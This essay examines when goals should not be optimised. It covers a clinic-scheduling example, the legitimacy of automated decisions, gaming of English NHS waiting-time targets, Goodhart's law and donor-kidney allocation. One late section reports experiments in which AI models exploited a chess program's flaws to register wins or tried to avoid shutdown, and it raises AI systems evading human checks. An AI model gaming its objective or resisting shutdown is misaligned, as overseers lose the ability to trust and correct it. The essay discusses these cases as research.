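# Goals and measures that algorithms should not optimise, even when they can

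## What it means to call a goal off-limits

Optimisation means choosing, from the options allowed, the one that scores highest on a stated objective. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) traces the rise of one early form to the Second World War, when mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union looked for the best large-scale plans that a limited budget would allow, for anything from wood production to air forces. Companies now use optimisation to route lorries and spread investments, and engineers use it to fit machine-learning models to data. Public bodies use it, or something close to it, to make decisions about people, such as who receives a treatment, when the school day starts and whom to investigate for fraud. Several of these uses drew objections that better calculations could not have answered, because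 the critics held that nobody should pursue the goal in that way, or that the body pursuing it had no right to.

### A clinic with a hundred appointments

Suppose a physiotherapy clinic has 100 appointments available next week and 200 patients who want one. Of the patients, 120 live in the town and 80 live in villages with a poor bus service. Based on past records, the manager expects 90 per cent of the town patients and 60 per cent of the village patients to turn up, and she wants to avoid empty slots.

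Her decision variable, the quantity she can set, is the number of appointments that go to villagers. Her objective, the quantity she wants to maximise, is the number of appointments that patients attend. Her constraints, the conditions that every allowed option must meet even if that lowers attendance, are that the appointments add up to 100 and that nobody gets two. Attendance is also a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what matters, which is presumably that people's backs and knees get better.

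Laufer and colleagues point out that writing down even a decision variable, which seems the most harmless of these parts, assumes a decision-maker with a given set of options. This skips the question of who is in control and whether they should be. Their example is a regulatory fine, which a model reduces to a single dollar amount even though it results from a long process of bureaucracy and deliberation.

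The clinic's problem can be solved by hand. Each appointment moved from the town to the villages reduces attended visits by 0.3 on average, so the optimum gives the villagers no appointments and yields 90 attended visits.

Someone will object that the villagers are no less ill and have no control over the bus timetable. The manager can respond in three ways. She can give this concern a weight in the objective. For example, if she thinks villagers should have about 30 appointments, she can subtract 0.4 from her score for each one short of that. Giving them none then scores 78 (90 minus 12), while giving them 30 scores 81, so they get 30. She can instead add a constraint that villagers get at least 30, which leads to the same 30 appointments and 81 visits. Or she can stop sorting patients by expected attendance and hand out appointments in the order people asked. If villagers ring up in proportion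 to their numbers, about 40 of them get appointments, and 78 patients in all turn up.

The weight and the constraint lead to the same policy on these figures, but they can lead to different ones when the figures change. Suppose text reminders raise attendance in the town to 95 per cent, while the bus company cuts a route and attendance from the villages falls to 50 per cent.

| The manager's answer | Village appointments and total visits before | The same after the change |
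|---|---|---|
| Maximise attendance only | 0 and 90 | 0 and 95 |
| Weight of 0.4 per missing village appointment | 30 and 81 | 0 and 95 |
| Constraint of at least 30 | 30 and 81 | 30 and 81.5 |
| Order of request | about 40 and 78 | about 40 and 77 |

Each village appointment now means 0.45 fewer visits overall, which is more than the weight of 0.4, so the weighted objective again gives the villagers no appointments, although nobody at the clinic has changed their mind about them. A weight protects the villagers only until the gain from moving their appointments exceeds it. If the manager set the weight above 1, no gain could exceed it, because moving one appointment can never add more than one visit, but this would just be a roundabout way of writing her constraint.

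Constraints also have a weakness. They rule out some options but provide no basis for choosing among the rest, so the optimum tends to sit on the boundary. Laufer and colleagues describe a property developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats and includes exactly the minimum. Likewise, the villagers get only the required 30 appointments, although they make up 40 per cent of the patients. The constraint is enough if the wrong was shutting the villagers out, but not if it was ranking sick people by how likely they are to keep an appointment, which the clinic still does. Only the queue ends that ranking. It results in 12 fewer visits a week than the original optimum, and whoever recommends it owes an explanation to the 12 people who would have been treated.

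Ordinary software involves the same choice. In CNRS News' *Optimisation and ethics* (2025), Odile Bellenguez, who studies decision tools at IMT Atlantique in Nantes, notes that "the best route" may be the fastest, the shortest or the cheapest, and that a route planner can keep drivers away from schools and hospitals even where passing them would save time. Whether a value is the objective or a constraint can matter more than which values are included. A city can hire private bus companies that maximise profit subject to a minimum service in poor districts, or it can run an agency that maximises access subject to a budget. Both arrangements include access and thrift, but Laufer and colleagues expect them to serve those districts very differently. Not every good thing belongs in the objective, since a car maker whose only goal was safety would keep its cars parked.

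### Why "optimal" justifies nothing

The queue could be described as a form of optimisation rather than a refusal to optimise, because it minimises the number of patients who go ahead of someone who asked earlier.

Any decision, however bad, is optimal if an analyst scores it 1 and every alternative 0. Laufer and colleagues base their warning about the word "optimal" on this fact. An analyst can make any decision the solution to some optimisation problem by narrowing the feasible set (the options that meet all the constraints) and choosing the objective to suit. Replacing "maximise" with "minimise" is enough to make the worst plan optimal. The fact that a decision is optimal is therefore no evidence about whether anyone should take it. Justifying the decision requires an argument for the chosen objective and constraints, which the calculation does not provide.

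Readers can't infer the modeller's motives from the model either. A shirt company that minimises the cost of its textiles may end up buying from a factory with dangerous working conditions. The equations would be the same whether the model's designer didn't know about the factory or knew and left it out. Alexis Tsoukias, a CNRS researcher on decision support, told CNRS News that in most situations the problem is "purely political". Choosing a criterion for sorting students into oversubscribed courses, for example, already favours some of them.

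All this is a reason not to boast, but much less of a reason not to write objectives down. An agency that has to name its objective in advance gives its critics something definite to challenge, and cannot choose an objective afterwards to justify its decision. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) supports this argument with a study by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang of the hand-made rules that American housing authorities use to rank applicants for assistance. The study found that the authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rent burdens, though helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic purpose. The authorities may have intended this, but they rarely gave their reasons, which were hard to reconstruct afterwards.

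Refusing to optimise a goal means ruling out a kind of reason for decisions. A clinic that adopts a queue for appointments no longer counts a patient's lower chance of attending against them. This is true even if someone can describe the result as optimal for some objective.

### Legitimacy, and what it is not

People rarely question a clinic manager's right to schedule appointments, but they question the right to decide more often as the stakes rise. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) define power as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect others' interests, and ask what could entitle anyone to it among free and equal people. Normative legitimacy is a decision-maker's actual moral right to hold and use power over others. Descriptive legitimacy, a concept that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, is the belief of those governed that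 power over them is rightful.

People's beliefs about whether an institution has the right to act as it does are often correct, but they can be mistaken. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all seemed upstanding until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think such mistakes are especially likely with automated decisions because firms keep the workings secret, the output looks objective, and people stop questioning an institution they deal with every day. Public belief is still useful because a company that needs public support can come under pressure to change, as Nike and Apple did over sweatshop labour.

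Legality is distinct from both legitimacy and permissibility. The government of apartheid South Africa acted under statutes but had no moral right to rule. Enforcing its law against murder was still justified, so an illegitimate power can do a permissible thing. Law can, however, transfer legitimacy. An employer who hires and fires under a legitimate government's labour law needs no further permission. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that a new justification is needed when the parties or the power change. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants for American courts deciding on detention before trial. It gave its maker, Northpointe, an influence over people's liberty that had belonged to the state.

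Accuracy and fairness concern how someone uses power, but they don't determine who is entitled to it. A gifted investor would manage a spendthrift friend's money better than the friend does, with real care and scrupulous procedure, but has no right to take it over. Someone can also be entitled to make a decision even if they make it unfairly. A girl who chooses her birthday dinner without considering her brother's tastes may not be fair to him, but the choice is still hers.

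The question of whether to make decisions this way at all therefore comes before the question of whether the decisions are fair. Barocas and colleagues give the example of facial analysis. Engineers can equalise its error rates across racial groups, but this doesn't help someone who fears that the authorities will use it for oppression. It may even harm that person's cause, because arguing over fair shares inside an unjust institution helps to sustain the institution. They add that campaigners often object to bias because that argument is easier to make, and that this can backfire because many firms find it fairly easy to equalise results between groups without addressing the larger complaint.

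Stone and Mittelstadt accept the order but accuse Barocas and colleagues of blurring the concept of legitimacy by treating inaccurate prediction as a threat to it. Their stricter view seems correct about what confers a right to decide, since owning a perfect predictor does not give anyone that right. But inaccuracy can still undermine legitimacy. If a child-protection agency separated families based on the output of a random-number generator, hardly anyone would call the practice legitimate, whatever the agency's mandate. The stricter view can accommodate this case, because a grant of power may come with conditions, and whoever breaks them acts outside the grant. A minimum level of accuracy can then be necessary for keeping the right to decide, though accuracy does not confer it. Philosophers dispute what does, and the main candidates are consent, publicly acceptable reasons and democratic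 authorisation.

### Weizenbaum's "ought not"

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes get them right. But he held that nobody ought to give them such tasks, because they would reach even a correct answer "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Ten years earlier he had published ELIZA, a simple program whose best-known script parodied a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, recalls that Weizenbaum also worried in 1972 that once no human is responsible for what the machine says, nobody has any basis on which to challenge it. He saw people losing what is now called contestability, the practical ability to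 challenge a decision that affects them, or the rule behind it, and have it changed.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly. He saw no objection to machine psychotherapy if it cured people, and he observed that a task nobody should do raises no special problem about computers. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) accepted that observation but still held that machines should not practise psychotherapy. Both men thought psychotherapy was sometimes worth practising, so his objection was to a machine doing it. Lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, he wrote, but one has to ask what harm comes with the cure. He feared that a machine's patients would come to regard themselves as mere objects. He presented this as a belief, supported only by an analogy with surgeons who end up seeing everyone as something to cut and sew.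 His objection did not depend on computers having limited intelligence, and he reminded McCarthy that the book had set no upper bound on it.

The 1976 passage contains two arguments. The first is that nobody should yet give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody yet knows how to make a computer wise. Advances in engineering could make this argument obsolete. The second is that the grounds on which a machine decides are unacceptable "always and necessarily", whatever progress machines make. This is much harder to prove. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) develops the second argument into an ethical sense of "uncomputable", which covers problems that a society judges unfit for computation even though a computer could handle them.

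### Three objections

People who call a goal off-limits may mean that the measure doesn't capture the goal, that the goal itself is wrong, or that whoever is pursuing it lacks the authority to do so. They often make all three complaints at once, but fixing one problem may not fix the others.

The clinic's measure fails if attended visits stop tracking recovery. Staff can fill appointments with reliable people who hardly need treatment. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target. Better measurement or less pressure to raise the number may fix this. The usual defence of such measures is that unaided judgement also fails, and that nobody counts those failures.

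A wrong goal stays wrong even when it is measured perfectly, but outsiders can find it hard to tell a wrong goal from a bad measure. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that an algorithm for identifying patients who would benefit from extra care underestimated the benefit to Black patients. The algorithm predicted healthcare costs, and Black patients had lower costs than equally ill patients of other races because they sought and received less care. The usual explanation is that the developers chose a poor proxy for need and that a better one would fix the problem. Barocas and colleagues raise the possibility that the health system wanted to cut its costs, in which case the proxy would have worked as intended and the goal itself would be at fault. The remedies for a wrong goal are to constrain the optimisation or refuse to do it, and the best reply from someone defending the goal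 is the clinic's 12 lost visits.

Now suppose that attendance tracks recovery perfectly, and that everyone, including the villagers, wants as much recovery as possible. A villager can still ask who gave the manager the right to decide for both groups. To answer properly, the manager must point to an authorisation, meaning the act or procedure by which the people subject to a decision, or their representatives, give someone the right to make it. (Weizenbaum's complaint fits none of the three exactly, but it is closest to this one, since he accepted the aim of therapy and allowed that a machine's answers might be correct.) The manager can fairly reply that somebody must fill the diary, that the health service appointed her to do it, and that a clinic seeking a new mandate for every rule would treat nobody. Her reply is much weaker if an engineer at a software supplier set the 0.4 without being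 asked to by the villagers or anyone answerable to them.

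## Hospital waiting-time targets in England

Unlike the manager of the physiotherapy clinic, who chose her own objective, managers of public hospitals in England in the early 2000s had to meet waiting-time targets set by ministers, and could lose their jobs over bad figures. Hardly anyone disputed the goal of shorter waits. The National Health Service (NHS) treats patients free of charge and rations planned care by making people wait, and in the early 1990s some had waited more than two years for a hospital bed. People disagreed mostly about whether the figures were good enough to judge managers by.

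### Stars and sackings

From 2001 the government gave each NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, ambulances or local care, a yearly rating of zero to three stars. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this regime "targets and terror" and compares it to a watered-down version of Soviet production planning. Each rating summed up about 50 kinds of target, including a small set of "key targets". Ambulance crews had to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours. The maximum wait for planned hospital treatment came down in steps from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to the Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. Managers gained more autonomy if their trust was rated well and risked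 dismissal if it was rated poorly.

The reported figures improved quickly. The ambulance standard dated from 1996, but in 1999–2000 some trusts still met it for only 40 per cent of urgent calls. It became a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst trust met it for nearly 70 per cent. In emergency departments, the share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004, although more people were coming in. By March 2003 almost nobody on the waiting list for planned admission in England had waited over 12 months, compared with 10 per cent of the list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

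### How trusts gamed the targets

Much of this data came from the trusts the government was rating. Bevan and Hood looked for gaming, meaning "hitting the target and missing the point", or letting performance slip wherever no target applies. Soviet managers had gamed targets in three well-known ways. They avoided beating a target by much, because the planners would raise it the next year. Those ahead of the target let their work slide back towards it, and most neglected whatever the plan didn't count, such as quality. Hood (2006), in *Gaming in targetworld*, used documents and interviews with senior British officials to argue that all three habits had reappeared under Tony Blair's government.

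Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times to under eight minutes. The number of responses normally falls unevenly as response times get longer, but these trusts reported a spike at eight minutes, presumably because someone had rewritten the times of ambulances that took slightly longer. Trusts also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, with some putting fewer than 10 per cent of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50 per cent.

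To meet a target of seeing emergency patients within four hours, some hospitals made them wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time, which kept those ambulances from other calls. Some cancelled operations during the weeks when the government was measuring. Another target required a bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, and hospitals met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Family doctors had to see patients within 48 hours, so many practices refused to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead, as a voter told an apparently baffled Tony Blair during the 2005 election campaign.

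The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Spot checks at 41 trusts revealed deliberate misreporting at three. In the worst case, an eye department met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

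Bevan and Hood collected studies in which between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations had gamed a target, and they expected the share to grow. In 2000 St George's, a London trust, twice reported its own poor transplant results and suspended the programme itself. A system that punishes bad figures penalises such candour.

They could not say how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the figures. Officially, 96 per cent of emergency patients were seen within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been, up from 69 per cent two years earlier. Patients may misremember, but the surveys suggest that the official figures were too high and that waits were getting shorter.

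Bevan and Hood did not want to abolish targets, because the known alternatives also had problems. They proposed regular audits of the data, more visits by inspectors, and some randomness in what the government checked and when, so that hospitals could not predict the checks.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The economist Charles Goodhart made his original claim about monetary policy in the 1970s. Central bankers had noticed stable statistical links between the money supply and the rest of the economy, and hoped to use them to steer the economy. Goodhart objected that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", because people change their behaviour when they know that someone will use the figures to control them.

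Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, similarly argued in a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes that the more officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more its use will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, contractors in Texarkana whose pay depended on test scores taught children the answers. Campbell's law covers both the rewritten ambulance times, which corrupted the indicator, and the eye department, where the target distorted the work even though the figures for new patients may have been perfectly accurate.

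The most familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities. It is stronger than Goodhart's own version, which described a tendency. Taken literally, Strathern's sentence rules out a target that distorts a measure somewhat and still improves the thing it measures.

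Bevan and Hood illustrate Goodhart's law with Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A later analysis of the historical data showed that statistical monitoring of deaths would have flagged him in 1988. But Shipman seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. If he had known about the monitoring and its thresholds, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below them.

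### Choosing the best score

A measure can also mislead even when nobody changes their behaviour in response to it. Suppose a health department ranks 100 hospitals and picks the top one. Each hospital's score is its true quality plus independent noise, such as luck with that year's patients. Quality and noise each follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

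The variances add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, which makes the average winning score 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Quality and noise contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average a hospital's score is half quality and half noise. The winner's true quality is therefore about 1.77 on average.

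The ranking is still useful. A hospital picked at random would have an average quality of 0, and even a perfect measure would raise the winner's average quality to only 2.51. The department can correct its expectations by halving every score. It can also choose better by measuring each hospital twice and averaging the scores, which raises the winner's average quality to about 2.05 if the noise in the two scores is independent. The same selection error occurs when a welfare agency investigates the people with the highest predicted risk of fraud, or when a social media company promotes the posts with the most expected clicks.

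Searching harder helps in this example, but only because extreme noise is rare. Suppose the noise follows a Cauchy distribution instead, which also looks like a bell but has much heavier tails, so that huge errors turn up regularly, as they might if clerks sometimes misplaced a decimal point. The winner is then nearly always the hospital with the largest error. (The table gives the median winning score for Cauchy noise, because the average is infinite.)

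| Noise | Hospitals to choose from | Winning score | Winner's true quality, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Normal | 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| Cauchy | 100 | about 46 | about 0.06 |
| Cauchy | 1,000 | about 460 | about 0.006 |

With Cauchy noise, searching through ten times as many hospitals selects one that scores much higher but is worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied this problem more generally in 2024. According to the summary of their results in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025), the outcome depends on whether extreme values are more common in the true goal or in the error. If they are more common in the goal, pushing the measure up remains worthwhile. As the error's tail gets heavier, the link between measure and goal among the top scorers weakens to nothing. It can also turn negative, so that further optimisation does harm, and for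 some distributions the harm has no limit.

In the example, the noise is the same whether or not the hospitals know about the ranking, but deliberate gaming changes it. The two problems need different remedies, because halving the scores would not deter a trust from rewriting its ambulance times and a surprise inspection would not remove luck. Surgeons' published death rates are subject to both luck and gaming. Only about 2 per cent of patients die, so a single extra death can greatly change a surgeon's figures for the year. Anecdotal evidence also suggests that publication makes surgeons reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who stand to gain most.

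### The case against government by numbers

Some scholars think the problem is more fundamental than badly designed targets. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials often turn to numbers because outsiders do not trust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for instance, developed strict cost-benefit rules as its opponents challenged its dams and waterways. Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check an organisation's paperwork and control systems instead of the work itself, so organisations put effort into being easy to audit.

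In *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), Jerry Muller, another historian, attacked what he called "metric fixation", the belief that standardised numbers can replace experienced judgement and that publishing them and attaching rewards to them will improve performance. Muller was happy for professionals to measure their work and learn from it. He mainly objected to using the results to reward and punish.

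These critics could find much to fault in the star ratings. One study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of its intensive care for adults. In the 1990s the Bristol Royal Infirmary had very high death rates in children's heart surgery, and Bevan and Hood point out that such a failure would not have lowered its rating. But a measure can miss a great deal and still make people better off, so the critics also need to show that patients would have done at least as well if ministers had left hospitals alone.

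### Evidence that the targets helped

Scotland and Wales gained control of their own health services in 1999, which allowed economists to compare them with England. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compares England with Scotland, which had targets but did not sack managers for missing them. It subtracts the change in Scottish waiting times between 1997–98 and 2003–04 from the change in English waiting times, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally.

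The share of people on the English waiting list who had waited more than six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points relative to Scotland. Propper and colleagues put the proportional fall at about 20 per cent for waits over six months, 35 per cent for waits over nine months and 60 per cent for waits over a year. Allowing for differences in spending, staffing or population health reduced the estimates but did not eliminate them.

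Scotland's published figures had looked better than England's. They showed almost nobody waiting over a year, but they left out patients whom the health service had coded as exceptions, for example because they had turned down an appointment or had a condition of low clinical priority. These patients made up 28 per cent of the Scottish waiting list in December 2002. Managers evidently can produce flattering statistics even when their jobs are not under threat.

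Propper and colleagues could not separate the effect of the targets from that of the sanctions, and their data didn't cover side effects. The Office of Health Economics (2016) describes a follow-up paper that found no damage to quality of care, measured by deaths and readmissions. This is reassuring, though Bevan and Hood regard crude death and readmission rates as poor measures of quality, useful mainly for prompting questions.

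Wales is in one way a better comparison, because it and England had similar policies, hospital organisation and resources before 2001, and afterwards differed mainly in the consequences for hospitals that failed (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009, *Naming & Shaming*). Propper and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which published waiting times in Wales compared badly with England's. In a third study, death rates rose in Welsh hospitals near the border, but the study included only one Welsh trust.

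The best evidence on patients' health concerns the four-hour limit. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) analysed 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then, hospitals had to meet the limit for 95 per cent of patients. In 2011–12, hospitals that missed this target in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient, while the average payment for treating a patient was $140. The same rule applied across England and no systematic data existed from before it, so Gruber and colleagues had no obvious comparison for their results.

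They instead estimated the target's effect from the distribution of patients' lengths of stay. Without a target, a graph of these stays should be a smooth curve, but the real graph has a large spike just before four hours. They fitted a smooth curve to stays of under three hours and over six hours 40 minutes, assuming that the target had little effect on those, and used it to estimate the distribution in between without the target. The gap between the two curves indicates how many patients left earlier because of the target. Stays in the affected range fell by 21 minutes on average, and by 59 minutes for patients who would otherwise have stayed past four hours.

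Patients who moved from one side of the four-hour line to the other could change the death rate on each side even if care stayed the same. To find the effect on deaths, Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the death rate that the new mix of patients would have had without any change in care, and compared it with the actual rate. The actual 30-day death rate was 0.4 percentage points lower, a reduction of 14 per cent. After a year, the reduction was about 3 per cent.

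These figures would be wrong if doctors had hurried the healthier patients through. Gruber and colleagues found that the patients who moved were similar in age to the others but had slightly worse medical histories, a difference that would tend to hide a benefit. Doctors also had little opportunity to choose, because usually only three or four patients were approaching the limit at a time.

The target distorted medical decisions. The admission rate rose by 4.6 percentage points, and the extra patients received little further treatment on the wards, so hospitals seem to have admitted them partly to end their recorded wait. Total costs rose by about 5 per cent. Gruber and colleagues estimate that, if the benefit lasts only a year, each year of life saved cost $43,000, which is around the top of the range British officials normally accept.

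The researchers think shorter waits saved these lives. Patients with the most serious diagnoses had the largest cuts in waiting and the largest fall in deaths, but their admissions rose no more than other patients'. On days when the wards were full, admissions rose less, but the effect on deaths was about the same. A column about the study, published on the economics website VoxEU, warns that these patterns do not prove causation. Later data are consistent with the researchers' view. Among 5.2 million patients admitted through English emergency departments between 2016 and 2018, more died when waits exceeded five hours, according to Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*.

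Bevan and Hood listed a peak in departures at four hours among the signs of gaming. Gruber and colleagues later studied the same kind of peak and found signs of false recording in fewer than 1 per cent of records. Most of the patients in the peak really had left sooner. Such a peak is good evidence that staff responded to a target, but researchers need a second source of information to tell whether staff changed the care or only the record.

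The study counts against the idea that doctors would have done best if left to their own judgement, which had apparently left some patients in these departments waiting for dangerously long. It does not show that the star ratings as a whole were justified, because it covers a later period and estimates what would happen if the government dropped the four-hour incentive while hospitals kept the staff and computer systems they had built around it.

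### English targets in 2025 and 2026

The government published the fifth and last set of star ratings in July 2005 (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). The four-hour limit remained, but in November 2010 the government lowered the required share of patients from 98 to 95 per cent, and major emergency departments have rarely reached the standard since. NHS England, the body that runs the service, set lower goals of 78 per cent for March 2026 and 82 per cent for March 2027. In 2017 it replaced the eight-minute ambulance rule with standards based largely on average response times. An average has no cutoff, so there is less to gain from falsely recording a nine-minute response as eight minutes.

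The government returned to ranking trusts in September 2025, when it began publishing quarterly league tables. It promised the best performers more freedom and said that managers at persistently poor ones could lose pay. The tables cover finance, safety and patients' experience as well as waiting, but they reduce these measures to a single ranking, much as the star ratings did.

### Does an unknown breaking point call for a limit?

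Maier and colleagues apply Goodhart's law to general-purpose AI, which developers train for a wide range of tasks. Training adjusts a model until it scores well on an objective, which is a proxy because nobody can write a formula for everything people want from such a system. The trained model does not fully satisfy even the proxy, because developers have limited data and computing power. Without the missing formula, nobody can work out in advance how common extreme errors will be, so developers can't know when further optimisation will start to do harm. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a "principled limit", which could mean stopping training early or restricting what the model can represent.

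They seem right that the breaking point is hard to locate in advance, though they acknowledge that their mathematical results cover only certain families of distributions. But their conclusion does not follow from this alone. English ministers had no complete formula for good emergency care, and could not have known how hard they could push the four-hour target before patients suffered. They pushed hard, and the target appears to have saved lives. An unknown breaking point also cannot be used to decide where to set a limit on optimisation. People lose benefits if the limit is too strict, and the damage happens before the limit is reached if it is too loose.

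People can also fail to predict a breaking point but notice it soon afterwards. In England, inspections, patient surveys and death records revealed much of the targets' effects, and the government could change the targets. Maier and colleagues reply that losing control of an AI system would be irreversible, and that a capable system would have an incentive to get around human checks before anyone could act. They cite as early signs experiments in which models exploited flaws in a chess program to register wins or tried to avoid being shut down.

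If they are right, a wide safety margin makes sense even though nobody knows exactly where the danger starts. But the argument then depends mostly on a prediction that advanced systems will tend to preserve themselves and resist correction. Maier and colleagues note that some researchers dispute this prediction, and Goodhart's law is not enough to settle the question.

### A better measure, weaker pressure or a ban

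A bad proxy can be improved if people can see what it leaves out and have the resources to collect the missing data. The eye department's target could have included follow-up appointments, and someone other than the ambulance trust could have recorded the trust's response times.

Weaker pressure makes more sense when an important part of the work is very hard to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that incentives that leave out key parts of a job seriously distort the work, whether they rely on a few good measures or many poor ones. A health department can still use waiting-time figures to decide where to send inspectors, without sacking anyone over them. It may have to accept slower progress, since Scotland's gentler regime left more people waiting.

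Proxy failure can justify banning a target only if the target does more harm than whatever would replace it, and neither a better measure nor weaker pressure to meet it would fix that. The case is strongest when the damage is severe and stays hidden until it can't be undone, as it was for the patients who went blind. On present evidence, the four-hour limit does not meet these conditions, despite the gaming. Even a ban justified by proxy failure is provisional. If someone invented a flawless measure of emergency care, critics who had objected only to gaming and error would have no reason to oppose maximising it.

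## Allocating donor organs by years of life gained

The American argument over donor kidneys was about the goal of allocation, so better data would not have settled it. Some people wanted each kidney to add as many years of life as possible. Others held that having fewer years left does not weaken a sick person's claim to a kidney.

The federally chartered Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating organs from deceased donors in the United States. In July 2012, 92,696 people were on its kidney waiting list, but surgeons transplanted only about 11,000 kidneys from deceased donors each year. Patients can survive for years on dialysis, which filters the blood, and the OPTN had come to rank them mainly by waiting time.

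OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) describes the faults of this queue. Kidneys that could have worked for decades often went to patients with only a few years to live. Young patients got old kidneys, outlived them and needed another transplant. *Deceased donor kidney allocation* cites an analysis of 9,250 transplants, which estimated that giving young donors' kidneys to elderly patients lost 27,500 years of kidney function.

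### Life years from transplant

The OPTN's board ordered a review in 2003, and a year later it asked the reviewers to consider ranking patients by the extra life a transplant would bring them. They developed a measure called life years from transplant, or LYFT. OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008), a consultation document, defines it as a patient's expected survival with a kidney from the available donor, minus expected survival on dialysis without one. Statistical models supply both estimates from facts such as age, diabetes and years already spent on dialysis. For example, a typical 55-year-old with diabetes would live 4 years on dialysis and 7.6 after a transplant, so this patient's LYFT is 3.6. The full calculation also counts a year on dialysis as only 0.8 of a year, because patients report a worse quality of life on it. (This makes LYFT a relative of the quality-adjusted life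 year.)

The committee that designed LYFT didn't want it to decide alone. It saw LYFT as a measure of utility and time on dialysis as a measure of justice, and combined them in a single score:

score = 0.8 × (1 − D) × LYFT + (0.2 + 0.8 × D) × years on dialysis

Here D is the quality of the kidney, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. (Patients whose antibodies rule out most donors got up to four extra points.) Suppose one patient would gain 10 years and has spent 1 year on dialysis, while another would gain 4 and has spent 6. For simplicity, assume these gains are the same for every kidney. For the best kidney, they score 8.2 and 4.4, so the patient with more to gain gets it. For a kidney with a D of 0.5, they score 4.6 and 5.2, so it goes to the patient who has waited longer. For the worst kidneys, only time on dialysis counts.

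The committee also had to decide how far ahead to look. It tried horizons from 10 to 30 years. Short ones favoured patients who would die soon on dialysis, while long ones favoured those with the most life ahead of them after a transplant. It eventually rejected any cutoff because kidney recipients tend to live a long time. A later British liver score used a five-year cutoff, with serious consequences for young patients.

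### From LYFT to longevity matching

LYFT did badly in consultation. Transplant centres complained that it used too many variables, and that a patient's rank could change so much from one donor to the next that centres wouldn't know whose medical tests to keep up to date. In *Moving kidney allocation forward*, a review for the American Society of Transplant Surgeons, Freeman, Matas and colleagues noted that there was no clear agreement about LYFT.

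In February 2011 the committee proposed a simpler plan. The best 20 per cent of kidneys would go first to the 20 per cent of adults with the longest expected survival after a transplant, a rule known as longevity matching. For the other kidneys, patients within 15 years of the donor's age would have priority. Later that year the committee heard that this age matching might break the law, and dropped it. It kept longevity matching, which came into force in 2014 alongside changes that helped patients who were hard to match or had joined the list late.

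In *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (2013), John Friedewald, who chaired the kidney committee, gave the board the projected effects of each version. The gains below are extra years of life from one year's supply of kidneys, compared with the old rules.

| Version | Projected gain in life-years | Transplants to patients over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing of kidneys | 34,026 | 10% |
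| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching (2011 plan) | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching only | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching only (2012 plan, later adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

The projected gain fell at each step as more kidneys went to older patients, apart from a one-point difference between the two age-matching plans. Moving from LYFT to the final plan gave up about 17,400 life-years a year, and patients over 50 got 52 per cent of the transplants instead of 29. (The 2008 consultation had predicted only "over 3,000" life-years for its blend of LYFT and dialysis time in the first year, so the figures in the table presumably come from purer versions or a different way of counting.)

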